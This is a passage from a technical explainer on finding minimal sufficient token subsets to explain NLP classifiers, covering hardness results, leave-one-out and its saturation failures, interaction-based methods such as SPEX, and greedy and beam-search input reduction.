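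Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset close to the smallest for every network. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* states that finding a baseline sufficient subset within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any ε above 0, where n is the number of tokens. Returning the whole text is always within a factor of n if at least one token is needed, so the theorem rules out nearly any improvement on returning everything as a guarantee for all networks.

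The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't establish this factor. It starts from the largest clique in a graph, which is the largest set of nodes that are all joined to one another, and builds a network whose smallest sufficient subset is every node outside that clique. The size of the largest clique is hard to approximate, but the number of nodes outside it is not, because those nodes form a vertex cover of the graph formed by the missing edges, and the method with the factor of two applies. For example, if the largest clique in a graph of 1,000 nodes has 10 nodes, the smallest sufficient subset has 990, and keeping all 1,000 is only 1% too many. The appendix also restates the theorem with the weaker factor n^(1/2−ε), which the clique argument doesn't establish either.

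The theorem is still true, and padding the satisfiability construction proves it. Take a formula with 10 variables that is false when they are all true, and add 990 inputs that the formula doesn't use. The network predicts "positive" if the formula is true or if all 1,000 inputs are 1. If the formula is satisfiable, at most 9 tokens are enough, and if it isn't, all 1,000 are necessary. A method that always came within a factor of 100 would return at most 900 tokens in the satisfiable case, so we could tell from the size of its output whether the formula is satisfiable.

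More padding rules out larger approximation factors. With m variables and n = m^c inputs in total, a satisfiable formula needs at most m − 1 tokens, while an unsatisfiable one needs all n. A method that approximates the minimum within a factor of n^(1−1/c) would return fewer than n tokens whenever the formula is satisfiable, since n^(1−1/c) × (m − 1) < n. Choosing c = 1/ε gives the factor in the theorem, and the network still has polynomial size for any fixed ε.

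*Unifying Formal Explanations* goes further and claims that no bounded approximation exists for the smallest sufficient subset of a single prediction. This is too strong. We can test the empty set with one forward pass. If it fails, the smallest sufficient subset has at least one word, so returning the whole text of n words gives a subset at most n times too large. The claim does hold for flipping subsets, because a method with any guarantee would have to return one whenever one exists, and deciding whether one exists is already NP-hard.

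Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove a related result for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. They minimize the squared error between the new output and the requested one, plus λ times a penalty for the change, where λ is a positive weight. They show that, unless P equals NP, for any polynomial p, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum for every network, where n is the number of units in the network. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

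An exponential factor like this can't apply to the number of erased tokens, which never exceeds the length of the text. It is possible here because the objective adds the error to a cost weighted by λ. When λ is tiny, a change that produces the requested output has a total close to zero, while a change that doesn't produce it still has a large error. Their theorem is therefore closer to the difficulty of finding any flipping subset than to that of finding a short one. For the distance to the closest input with a different label, they cite an earlier result that rules out an approximation guarantee better than roughly the natural logarithm of the number of neurons, again unless P equals NP.

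### Robust and probabilistic subsets are harder still

Barceló and colleagues compare three types of model with inputs of 0 or 1. A perceptron is a linear model that adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold. Free binary decision diagrams generalise decision trees by letting branches merge again. Multilayer perceptrons are ordinary neural networks with hidden layers. In their paper, a sufficient subset must preserve the output for every possible value of the other inputs.

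| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this subset sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient subset of at most k inputs? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the output? | P | P | NP-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check quickly, as every "yes" answer does in NP. If a subset isn't robust, a single replacement that changes the label proves it.

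The decision-diagram column shows that even when a model is easy to check, finding the explanation with the fewest features can be hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* credits Barceló and colleagues with the same hardness result for ordinary decision trees. The difficulty comes from requiring the prediction to hold for all replacements. With one fixed replacement value, the problem is easy for decision trees. Each path from the root to a leaf determines which features we must keep and which we must erase to reach that leaf. We can therefore check every leaf with the original label, discard those that no choice of kept features reaches, and pick the one that requires keeping the fewest features.

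The overview by Artelt and colleagues appears to contradict some of this, because it lists the smallest sufficient subset as findable in polynomial time for monotone classifiers and decision trees. The vertex-cover network is a counterexample for monotone classifiers, unless P equals NP. Its inputs are 0 or 1, and the worst replacement for an erased token is always 0, so a subset that preserves the prediction when all erased tokens are set to 0 preserves it under every replacement. The smallest robust subset is therefore also the smallest vertex cover. The polynomial results probably concern irreducible subsets, which are easy to find in both types of model when sufficiency has to hold for every replacement.

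*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* extends the results for multilayer networks from binary inputs to inputs that can be any number. For ReLU networks, it proves that finding the smallest subset is NP-complete for baseline sufficiency, Σ₂ᵖ-complete for robust sufficiency and NP^PP-hard for probabilistic sufficiency.

The proof for robust sufficiency uses a problem about implicants. An implicant of a formula is a partial choice of values that makes the formula true whatever the other variables are, so it is a robust sufficient subset under a different name. The hard problem, shortest implicant core, takes one particular term of a formula and asks for the smallest part of it that is still an implicant. A network built directly from the formula would also allow subsets with variables from outside that term. The reduction prevents this in three steps:

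1. It makes k + 1 copies of every variable outside the term.
2. It writes one version of the formula for each set of copies, and requires all k + 1 versions to be true.
3. A subset of at most k tokens can touch the copied variables of at most k versions. At least one version is left with none of its outside variables fixed, so the subset has to work using the term alone.

To allow any number as a replacement, Bassan and colleagues add units that detect whether an input differs from both 0 and 1. If any input does, the network gives the original label. Only replacements made of 0s and 1s can then change the label, so the proof for binary inputs still works.

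The copies also weaken the approximation result. They can multiply the number of inputs by almost n, so a factor close to n in the original problem is only close to the square root of the number of inputs in the network. For robust subsets, Bassan and colleagues therefore prove that approximation is hard up to a factor of n^(1/2−ε), where n is now the number of network inputs.

For probabilistic sufficiency, checking one candidate means deciding whether a large enough share of the replacements keeps the label. PP is the class of such questions about shares, for example whether more than half of all choices of values satisfy a formula. NP^PP contains the problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it got instant answers to PP questions. Bassan and colleagues prove the result by starting from an earlier proof for logical formulas, with replacements drawn uniformly from 0 and 1, and turning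 each formula into a network.

If some error is acceptable, sampling makes it feasible to check one candidate subset, but it doesn't remove the search over candidates. For example, if the distribution always produces the same replacement, probabilistic sufficiency is the same as baseline sufficiency, and the vertex-cover construction applies.

### When a method can only run the model

All the results so far depend on the assumption that P and NP differ. A simpler argument doesn't need that assumption, but it applies only to methods that treat the model as a black box, meaning they can run it on any input they choose but can't look at its weights.

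Suppose a model predicts "positive" for the full text and for one secret subset of k tokens, and "negative" for every other subset. Testing a wrong set of k tokens rules out only that set, and testing a set of any other size rules out none of the candidates. A method therefore has to test nearly all C(n,k) sets of size k in the worst case, and about half of them on average if the secret subset is random. For 10 tokens out of 50, that is about 10 billion forward passes in the worst case and 5 billion on average. Until the method finds the secret subset, the only sufficient subset it can return is the full text.

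For the monotone classifier in the last section, any 26 of the 50 tokens were sufficient, but only one set of 25 was. Finding that set requires an equally exhaustive search. However, any set of 26 is only one token larger than the smallest sufficient set, so a close approximation requires no search.

Reading a network's weights can reveal the secret subset. A network needs only two hidden units to compute the secret-subset example. The first is ReLU(a − b − k + 1), where a is the number of kept tokens from the secret subset and b is the number of other kept tokens. It equals 1 when the kept tokens are exactly the secret subset, and 0 otherwise. The second, ReLU(a + b − n + 1), equals 1 only for the full text. The network predicts "positive" if either unit is 1. In the first unit, the secret tokens have a weight of +1 and all the others have −1.

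The weights of the vertex-cover network encode the whole graph, but finding the smallest cover is still NP-hard even for a method that can read them. Together, the two arguments show that a black-box method needs too many queries for some models, and that a method that reads the weights has to solve an NP-hard problem for others.

The black-box argument also assumes that the model's probabilities can't guide the search. In the secret-subset example, they might be 0.9 for the two "positive" inputs and 0.1 for all others. Real classifiers usually respond more gradually, so a drop from 0.97 to 0.80 after one erasure can help determine what to try next. But a search guided this way isn't guaranteed to find the smallest subset.

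### Do the theorems cover transformers?

BERT is a transformer, a type of network in which attention layers pass information between tokens and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. None of the theorems above is stated directly for transformers. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves its hardness results for multilayer perceptrons and extends them to any architecture that is at least as expressive, including transformers. This extension is reasonable, but it relies on a transformer being able to imitate the multilayer perceptrons used in the proofs without growing too large.

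For the vertex-cover network, we can check this directly. If we leave out the normalisation steps that real transformers apply between layers, two layers are enough:

1. The starting vector of each token has one coordinate for every position in the text, with a 1 at the token's own position and 0 at the others. One more coordinate, t, is 1 for an original token and 0 for a mask token.
2. The first layer's attention does nothing. Its feed-forward part computes ReLU(p_j + t − 1) for every position j, where p_j is the coordinate for that position. The result is 1 only at the token's own position, and only if the token hasn't been erased.
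3. The second layer's attention gives every token the same weight and so averages these results. Each token now has the value x_j / n for every position j, where x_j is 1 if token j is present and 0 if it has been erased.
4. The second feed-forward part computes ReLU(1/n − x_u/n − x_v/n) for every edge. The output layer adds up these values and predicts "positive" if the sum is below 1/(2n).

This is the earlier network with every value divided by n, so the smallest sufficient subset is again the smallest vertex cover. The erasure question is also in NP for transformers, since one forward pass takes polynomial time. So it is NP-complete for this simplified type of transformer.

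Unless P equals NP, no fast method works for all transformers, but the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard for BERT-base. The construction in the proof needs vectors with more than n numbers and a hidden unit for every edge, so the network has to grow with the text. BERT-base uses 768 numbers per token and the same weights for every text.

### How much a worst-case result proves

All the hardness theorems above describe how the worst case grows as texts and networks get larger, and they set no minimum time for a particular trained model. BERT-base reads at most 512 tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, a table could list the smallest sufficient subset for each of them. Nobody could build that table, but its existence means that the classes P and NP can't separate easy from hard for one fixed model.

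Many instances of an NP-complete problem are also easy. In a ring of any size, the smallest vertex cover contains half the nodes, rounded up, and we can find it without a search. A network built from a ring is easy to explain if we recognise the ring in its weights. The hard cases come from graphs without such simple structure, and nobody has shown that training on film reviews produces networks like the ones built from those graphs.

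The search can also be easier when the smallest subset is small. If k stays at 5 while the text gets longer, the number of passes needed to test all sets of up to 5 tokens grows roughly as n⁵, which is polynomial but can still be too many to run. Vertex cover allows a much faster search. At least one end of every edge has to be in the set, so the search can pick an uncovered edge, try one end and then the other, and repeat this up to k times. For k = 10, it has at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of choices to follow, whether the graph has 50 nodes or 5,000, while testing all sets of 10 out of 120 would take 116 trillion passes. This search works because the graph is visible in the weights, and trained networks have no known structure that allows the same approach.

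The theorems also don't show that approximate methods usually do badly. A method without a guarantee can still return a smallest subset for most real texts. Bassan and colleagues say in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that their limits don't directly apply to the running time of heuristics. They add that many heuristics have scaling problems, and often simplify the input first or focus on predictions where one label is far ahead of the others.

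Artelt and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for counterfactual explanations. Heuristics often stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere, but people may still find the resulting explanations useful. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers study average cases more, and that it may be reasonable to settle for an explanation with good properties when the best one is too hard to compute. If an application needs the best explanation, they argue, the difficulty of computing it may be a reason to choose a different type of model.

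## What does leave-one-out measure, and when is it wrong?

The simplest way to avoid searching through subsets is to erase each token once, by itself, and record how the prediction changes. This method is leave-one-out. If y is the label that the model predicted and f(y|x) is its probability, the score of token i is:

s_i = f(y|x) − f(y|x without i)

The score is positive if removing the token makes the model less confident in its prediction, and negative if removing it makes the model more confident, as removing "revelatory" did for Li and colleagues' network.

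Scoring n tokens with leave-one-out takes n + 1 forward passes, one for the full text and one for each version with a single token removed. For 50 tokens that is 51 passes, whereas testing every subset would take 1.1 × 10^15.

The definition also works for language models that write text. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) keeps the model's original response fixed and removes one sentence or paragraph of the prompt at a time. Each passage's score is the drop in the log-probability of that response when the passage is removed. This requires the model's probabilities, which commercial interfaces typically don't provide in full (*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026).

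If erasing one token changes the label, leave-one-out has found a smallest subset that does so, because erasing nothing can't change the label. If no single erasure changes it, the scores describe only the full text and the n versions with one token erased. People still use these scores to guess which larger sets of tokens matter, and whether the guess is right depends on how the model combines the tokens.

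### One backward pass instead of n forward passes

The gradient that Feng and colleagues use in place of actual removal comes from treating the probability as a function of the token vectors e_1, ..., e_n:

1. Suppose that erasing token i means replacing e_i with the zero vector. The vector then changes by −e_i.
2. For a small change, the probability changes by roughly the dot product of that change with ∇_i f, the gradient of f(y|x) for token i.
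3. So f(y|x without i) ≈ f(y|x) − e_i · ∇_i f.
4. Substituting this into the definition gives s_i ≈ e_i · ∇_i f.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens. Multiplying an input by its gradient implicitly compares it with an input of all zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The result can therefore differ from the score for deleting the word and closing the gap.

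Feng and colleagues used the gradient approximation in all their experiments because it chose the same words for removal as actual leave-one-out. That supports the approximate ranking, at least for the least important word, but the scores can be far off. Suppose a two-label classifier produces a logit of 3, which it converts into a probability of 0.95 with 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). If one word contributes 4 to the logit, erasing it lowers the logit to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the word's true score is 0.68. The slope of the probability curve at a logit of 3 is only 0.045, so the gradient approximation gives 4 × 0.045 = 0.18.

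Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that a linear approximation can underestimate the effect of a deletion. In this example, taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability removes the error, because the word contributes a fixed amount to the logit.

### When ranking the scores is enough

Leave-one-out solves both subset problems if each word contributes a fixed amount to the logit, regardless of which other words are present. Erasing a word then lowers the logit by exactly that word's contribution, so sorting words by their scores works for the same reason it does for linear classifiers. Measuring the scores in probabilities changes their values but not their order, because the probability always rises with the logit.

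Suppose a classifier's logit starts at −3.5, and the classifier adds 3 for "funny", 2 for "warm" and 1.5 for "charming" and subtracts 1 for "overlong". The final logit is 2, and any logit above 0 means "positive". To find the smallest sufficient subset, we keep the highest-scoring words until the logit is positive. "Funny" alone gives −0.5, and "funny" with "warm" gives 1.5, so the smallest sufficient subset has two words. To find the smallest flipping subset, we erase the highest-scoring words first. Erasing "funny" lowers the logit to −1, so the smallest flipping subset has one word.

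Feng and colleagues warn that a heatmap suggests this kind of weighted sum even when the model doesn't compute one. As a model that does compute one, they mention the deep averaging network, which averages the word vectors. Even that network usually passes the average through hidden layers, where one word's effect can depend on the others.

A large language model can still behave almost additively on some texts. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the score for removing a whole paragraph and the sum of the scores for its sentences on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. But most paragraphs probably have little effect on the answer, so a few influential ones could account for much of the correlation. The comparison also covers only sentences in the same paragraph, while the facts needed to answer a HotpotQA question are often in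 different paragraphs.

### Redundant words score zero

Suppose a classifier's logit is 3 if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or both, and −3 if it contains neither. The classifier gives a review with both words a 0.95 probability of being positive. Erasing either word alone leaves the logit at 3, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, the same as an irrelevant word like "the". Yet these are the only two words that affect the prediction, and erasing both reduces the probability to 0.05.

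Leave-one-out can be wrong when the output is saturated, meaning that removing one token barely changes it because others supply the same evidence. The usual source for this argument is Shrikumar and colleagues, who illustrate it with a tiny network whose output is equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the same unit that computed "a or b" in the satisfiability construction. When a and b are both 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1. The gradient is also zero there, so the faster gradient approximation doesn't help. An earlier version of their work, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), had already criticised gradient methods for giving misleading results where the gradient is zero.

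Their alternative, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's value with its value on a reference input and divides the difference among the unit's inputs. With a reference of a = b = 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, and each input receives 0.5, which correctly shows that both contributed. But DeepLIFT also assigns 0.5 to each input of a network that outputs the average of a and b, where losing one input halves the output. The shares alone therefore don't show whether one of the two words would have been enough.

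All five words of "Highly recommended, worth every penny" score zero for the same reason, so leave-one-out can't rank them at all.

### Words that work only in combination

In other cases the scores add up to more than the words' combined effect. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive because of the phrase "not bad", and 0.20 if either or both words are missing. Erasing both words lowers the probability by 0.70, but so does erasing either one, so each word scores 0.70 and the total is 1.40.

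This double counting can lead to the wrong subset. Take a classifier whose logit starts at −2, rises by 4 if "not" and "bad" are both present, and rises by 3 if "great" is present. A review with all three words has a logit of 5. On the logit scale, "not" and "bad" score 4 each and "great" scores 3. Keeping the highest-scoring words until the label is "positive" gives "not bad", but "great" alone would have been enough.

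One quantity explains the errors for both the synonyms and "not bad". The interaction between tokens i and j is:

I_ij = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without i and j)

Here f is the probability of the predicted label. Rearranging the definitions gives s_i + s_j − I_ij as the effect of erasing both tokens. For "superb" and "excellent", the interaction is 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90, so the joint effect is 0 + 0 + 0.90 = 0.90. For "not bad", the interaction is 0.70, so the joint effect is 0.70 + 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.70. Adding two tokens' leave-one-out scores gives the effect of erasing both only if their interaction is zero.

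Measuring every pairwise interaction in a 50-token text takes another 1,225 forward passes, which is feasible but doesn't cover larger groups. If three words each supply the same evidence, erasing any one or two of them has no effect, so their leave-one-out scores and pairwise interactions are all zero.

### The scores change as words disappear

The interaction I_ij is also the amount by which token j's score falls when we delete token i. If we delete "highly" from the five-word review, the scores of "worth", "every" and "penny" rise from 0 to 1, because the prediction now depends on the second phrase. "Recommended" still scores 0, because its phrase is already incomplete.

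Feng and colleagues found such a jump in a real model. They studied a question-answering system on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a span of a given passage. One passage described how Death Wish Coffee won a free commercial in a contest run by QuickBooks, and the question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" They repeatedly deleted the lowest-scoring word and recomputed the scores. After they deleted "contest", "advertisement" had the highest score, but it dropped to the lowest when they deleted "QuickBooks" next.

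Deleting the word with the lowest score still changed the ranking of the others. A single heatmap of the original question cannot show this change, so greedy elimination rescores the remaining words after every deletion, which requires extra passes through the model.

A low score can be correct even when a human reader needs the word. In the question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. Without it, a reader can't tell which of the two teams in the passage the question is about. But the model gave the same answer with almost the same confidence when the word was removed, so the low score accurately reflected the model's behaviour. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem in this case to the model rather than to leave-one-out.

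### Should a plausible word fill the gap?

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) raises a separate objection, that a sentence with a zero vector in place of a word is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The classifier may lose confidence because the input is strange, and an unimportant word then gets a high score. In the paper's examples, zero erasure gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to".

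They propose filling the gap with every word that could plausibly stand there and averaging the predictions:

f(y|x without i) = Σ_w p(w | x without i) × f(y | x with w in position i)

BERT supplies the probabilities p(w | x without i). To avoid running the classifier on BERT's whole vocabulary, Kim and colleagues include only words with a probability above 0.00001. They compare predictions by log odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), instead of subtracting probabilities.

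The method scores a word by comparing it with the words that could have replaced it. Unlike zero erasure, it counted the word "bit" against the negative label in a negative review that began "it's a bit disappointing", because alternatives such as "very" would have made the criticism stronger.

To compare the methods, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring words of 700 film-review sentences one at a time with words sampled from BERT, up to 20% of each sentence. They measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, which should be small if the scores pick out the words that matter. The area was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.528 for the zero vector and 0.517 for an unknown-word token.

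Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced this result in *Double Trouble* and then questioned the test. Input marginalisation and the test both use BERT to replace words, so the test favours the method. When they deleted the words instead, plain leave-one-out did better, since it also removes the word and closes the gap. On the same kind of film reviews, it scored 0.424 and input marginalisation scored 0.473, where lower is better. With BERT replacements, leave-one-out scored 0.507 and input marginalisation 0.492.

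Pham and colleagues used six measures and three datasets in total. Besides film reviews, the datasets covered pairs of sentences, where the classifier decides whether one follows from the other, and reading comprehension with about 300 tokens per example. Not every measure was applied to every dataset. Four of the measures don't have the bias described above:

- Two versions of a retraining test delete or replace the highest-scoring words throughout the film-review data, train new classifiers and measure how much accuracy they lose. With the top 10% of words deleted, accuracy fell from about 92.6% to 74.6% for leave-one-out and 76.2% for input marginalisation. Deleting random words left it at 89.2%. This was the only significant difference in six comparisons, with a p-value of 0.037, so it could easily be chance.
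- Agreement with words that people had marked as important was better for leave-one-out on all three datasets. On reading comprehension its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.23 against 0.09.
- In the last test, they randomised the classifier's final layer, which should change the scores. On film reviews, the leave-one-out score of a word changed sign 71% of the time, and the input-marginalisation score 62% of the time.

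The weak response to randomisation follows from the formula. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 from the surrounding words. The average over replacements is therefore almost identical to the original prediction, so "hot" scores nearly zero however the classifier uses it. This resembles saturation, except that the redundancy is in the language, because the other words imply "hot" even if the classifier depends on seeing it.

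Pham and colleagues also conclude that the unnatural gap left by a deleted token doesn't disturb the classifier much. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on reading comprehension. Their conclusion is plausible, but accuracy changes only when a predicted label does, so these figures can't rule out smaller distortions of confidence. Accuracy would also stay high if the evidence were saturated, with the remaining words enough to support the prediction.

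Kim and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish that BERT's guesses improve leave-one-out, and the extra computation is hard to justify for a single missing word. The case for using BERT is stronger when many words are missing. LIME, which erases random groups of words and fits a simple model to the results, removes about half the words in each sample, and this lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling the gaps with BERT's top guess slightly but consistently improved LIME on the retraining tests, but didn't improve its agreement with people. A search for a small sufficient subset erases even more of the text, so the choice of replacement matters more for that search than for leave-one-out.

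*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies the leave-one-out idea to generative models. It compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one token of the prompt is left unspecified. The method uses only the language model's own next-token probabilities, without a second model to propose replacements.

### Saturation in current language models

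The failure in the artificial "superb" and "excellent" example is also common in long documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about reports, financial filings and other documents that often state a fact more than once, for example in a chart and again in the text. In their main sample of 154 questions, 19.5% had an exact copy of a required fact outside the location the benchmark listed as evidence.

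They took questions that a model had answered correctly and masked either the listed location or every location where they had found the fact. As a control, they masked the listed location for facts that appeared nowhere else. The table gives the share of answers that stayed correct:

| Model | Listed location masked | All locations masked | Control: fact with no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
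| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Leave-one-out would rate the listed location as unnecessary for most of these answers. Yet 41% to 56% of the answers survived when only that location was masked and failed when all the copies were masked too. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model for the facts with copies. A language model made the original annotations, and two people checked a subset of them. But the difference is large for all four models.

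According to Yuan and colleagues, masking one location tests whether that location is necessary, and masking all of them tests whether the answer depends on the fact. If two locations contain the same fact, no combination of masks can identify which one the model used.

Reasoning text has a similar pattern. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) applied leave-one-out to the steps that four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote before answering mathematics problems. At most 8.9% of the steps were necessary in any combination of model and dataset, and for one combination none were. Several steps may contain the same intermediate result, so these figures don't show that the models could have skipped 90% of the steps. The paper argues separately for redundancy by cutting the reasoning short, which removes many steps together.

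*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every agent in a group has an identical copy. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives none of them credit.

### Recovering the interactions

Some recent methods estimate how groups of tokens interact without testing every group. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which makes "fails" look like praise. SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

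SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one coefficient for each possible group of tokens, known as a Fourier expansion. For the two synonyms, let a be 1 if "superb" is present and −1 if it is missing, and let b do the same for "excellent". The logit is then exactly:

logit = 1.5 + 1.5a + 1.5b − 1.5ab

This gives 3 when at least one of the words is present and −3 when both are missing. The coefficients of a and b are positive although both leave-one-out scores are zero, because each coefficient averages over texts with and without the other word. The coefficient of ab is negative because the two words are redundant.

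Without the last term, the best fit would be 1.5 + 1.5a + 1.5b, which is off by 1.5 for every combination and explains only two-thirds of the variance. More data can't improve it, because no sum of separate word effects fits the four values. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed this on real models. As they added more masks, a linear model fitted to the masked texts stopped getting more accurate, while a model with interactions kept improving.

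A text of n tokens has 2^n coefficients, so these methods depend on nearly all of them being close to zero. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, then decodes the model's outputs to find the few large coefficients. It works with around 1,000 tokens or sentences, while earlier methods for interactions became impractical at about 20. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that give each feature one score. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary.

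For an input with 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 forward passes, compared with 101 for leave-one-out. ProxySPEX achieves similar accuracy with about a tenth as many passes as SPEX by using a regularity in the interactions. When a group of features had a large coefficient, the groups formed by removing one feature usually did too, over 80% of the time in two tasks. Decision trees that build up combinations one feature at a time are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX fits a set of trees to the model's outputs on random masks and extracts the coefficients from the trees.

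The fitted function can also replace the network in a subset search. Butler and colleagues look for the r features that would change the output most if removed together. This kind of search becomes infeasible on long texts when run on the network itself. For a function with a few hundred coefficients, they can write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, and solve it in negligible time compared with running the language model. Removing the features they found changed the language model's output over 20% more than removing those chosen by a linear model.

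That solution is optimal only for the fitted function. One forward pass can confirm that a proposed set changes the real model's label, but it can't rule out a smaller set that does the same. Random masks also rarely produce very small subsets. A random mask of a 50-token text keeps about 25 tokens on average, and fewer than one in 100 million keeps five or fewer. If the smallest sufficient subset has five tokens, the fitted function has to extrapolate to texts much shorter than almost all of the ones it was fitted on.

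## How do greedy and beam search look for a small subset, and how close do they come?

Leave-one-out scores change whenever a word disappears, so a search that deletes words has to keep rescoring the ones that are left. Greedy elimination does this as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the label.
2. Erase each remaining token by itself, run the model, and put the token back. With m tokens left, this takes m forward passes.
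3. Permanently erase the token whose absence lowers the probability of the recorded label the least.
4. If the label changes, restore that token and stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Greedy elimination takes n + (n − 1) + ... + 1 = n(n+1)/2 passes if it continues until no tokens are left. That is 1,275 passes for 50 tokens and 7,260 for 120. Deleting tokens in a fixed order takes only n passes, so greedy elimination uses most of its passes to choose which token to delete next.

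Feng and colleagues' version, input reduction, uses the gradient to find the least important word at each step. It reduced the nine-word question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" to "did practice Super", and the model still answered "Stanford University". The last deletion lowered the model's confidence in the start of that answer from 0.93 to 0.40, and in the end from 0.90 to 0.50. A rule that required confidence of at least 0.85 would have stopped one word earlier, at "Where did practice Super".

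### Keeping several candidates

Beam search keeps several partly reduced texts at each step instead of one. In the version by Feng and colleagues, the search may remove any of the k least important words from a candidate, provided that the prediction stays the same. The beam narrows as the text gets shorter. For a current length of L words, its width is

max(1, min(k, L − 3))

They set the maximum width k to five because larger beams gave comparable results. The width is five for texts of eight or more words, four for seven words, three for six and two for five. For four words or fewer, the search is ordinary greedy elimination.

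The five-word review "Highly recommended, worth every penny" shows what the width changes. Its classifier answers "positive" if words 1 and 2 are both present, or if words 3, 4 and 5 are. All five words score zero at first, so the search needs a rule for ties. The table breaks ties from left to right, keeps the width constant and lists the candidates that still have the original label:

| Words left | Greedy | Beam of two | Beam of three |
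|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {2,3,4,5} | {2,3,4,5}, {1,3,4,5} | {2,3,4,5}, {1,3,4,5}, {1,2,4,5} |
| 3 | {3,4,5} | {3,4,5} | {3,4,5}, {1,2,5}, {1,2,4} |
| 2 | none | none | {1,2} |

Greedy elimination erases word 1, which breaks the first phrase and makes word 2 useless. It then erases word 2 and stops at {3,4,5}, because any further deletion changes the label. A beam of width two does no better, because both of its candidates have lost a word from the first phrase. A beam of width three also tries erasing word 3, which leads to the smallest sufficient subset, {1,2}. With the narrowing rule above, the width for a five-word text can't exceed two, so the search would return {3,4,5} however large k is.

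The error doesn't depend on ties. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 with the first phrase alone, 0.95 with the second alone, and the higher of the two when both are present. Erasing "highly" then leaves the confidence unchanged, while erasing "worth" lowers it by 0.05. Greedy elimination therefore keeps the longer phrase because it is slightly stronger evidence.

Greedy elimination can't restore a word once it has deleted it, so it can end with many more words than the smallest subset has. In the star-shaped vertex-cover network, erasing the central token first left ten tokens instead of one. Greedy elimination can also be slower than exact search. On the five-word review, it takes 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 passes after the initial one to reach the wrong answer, while testing sets from the smallest upward finds {1,2} in seven.

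### How short do the reduced inputs get?

Feng and colleagues tested beam search on three tasks: questions about a passage (SQuAD), questions about an image (VQA), and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the second sentence. On average, 2.27 words remained on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. In one SNLI example, beam search reduced "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing". The model still predicted a contradiction, but its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706.

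These averages limit how far the search can be from the optimum. If at least one word has to stay, the smallest sufficient subset can't average less than one word, so the search kept an average of at most 0.50 unnecessary words per example on SNLI, 1.27 on SQuAD and 1.30 on VQA. The excess could still be large in relative terms, since a two-word result could be twice the smallest possible size. But a two-word result is easy to check by testing every word alone, which takes seven passes for the dancing sentence.

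All three model designs predate BERT, so the lengths may not carry over to it. The lengths also depend on how a model was trained. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to be less certain about reduced inputs, the average lengths rose to 4.97, 2.20 and 2.87 words, while accuracy on the original inputs hardly changed.

### Searching past the first label change

Stopping at the first label change causes a separate error, because deleting more tokens may restore the original label and leave a smaller sufficient subset. In the satisfiability example with the clauses "x₁", "not x₂" and "not x₃", one-by-one deletion kept all three tokens for this reason, although token 1 alone was sufficient.

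Carter and colleagues avoid stopping early by deleting everything first and then working backwards. They look for what they call sufficient input subsets, sets of tokens that keep the model's score at or above a threshold:

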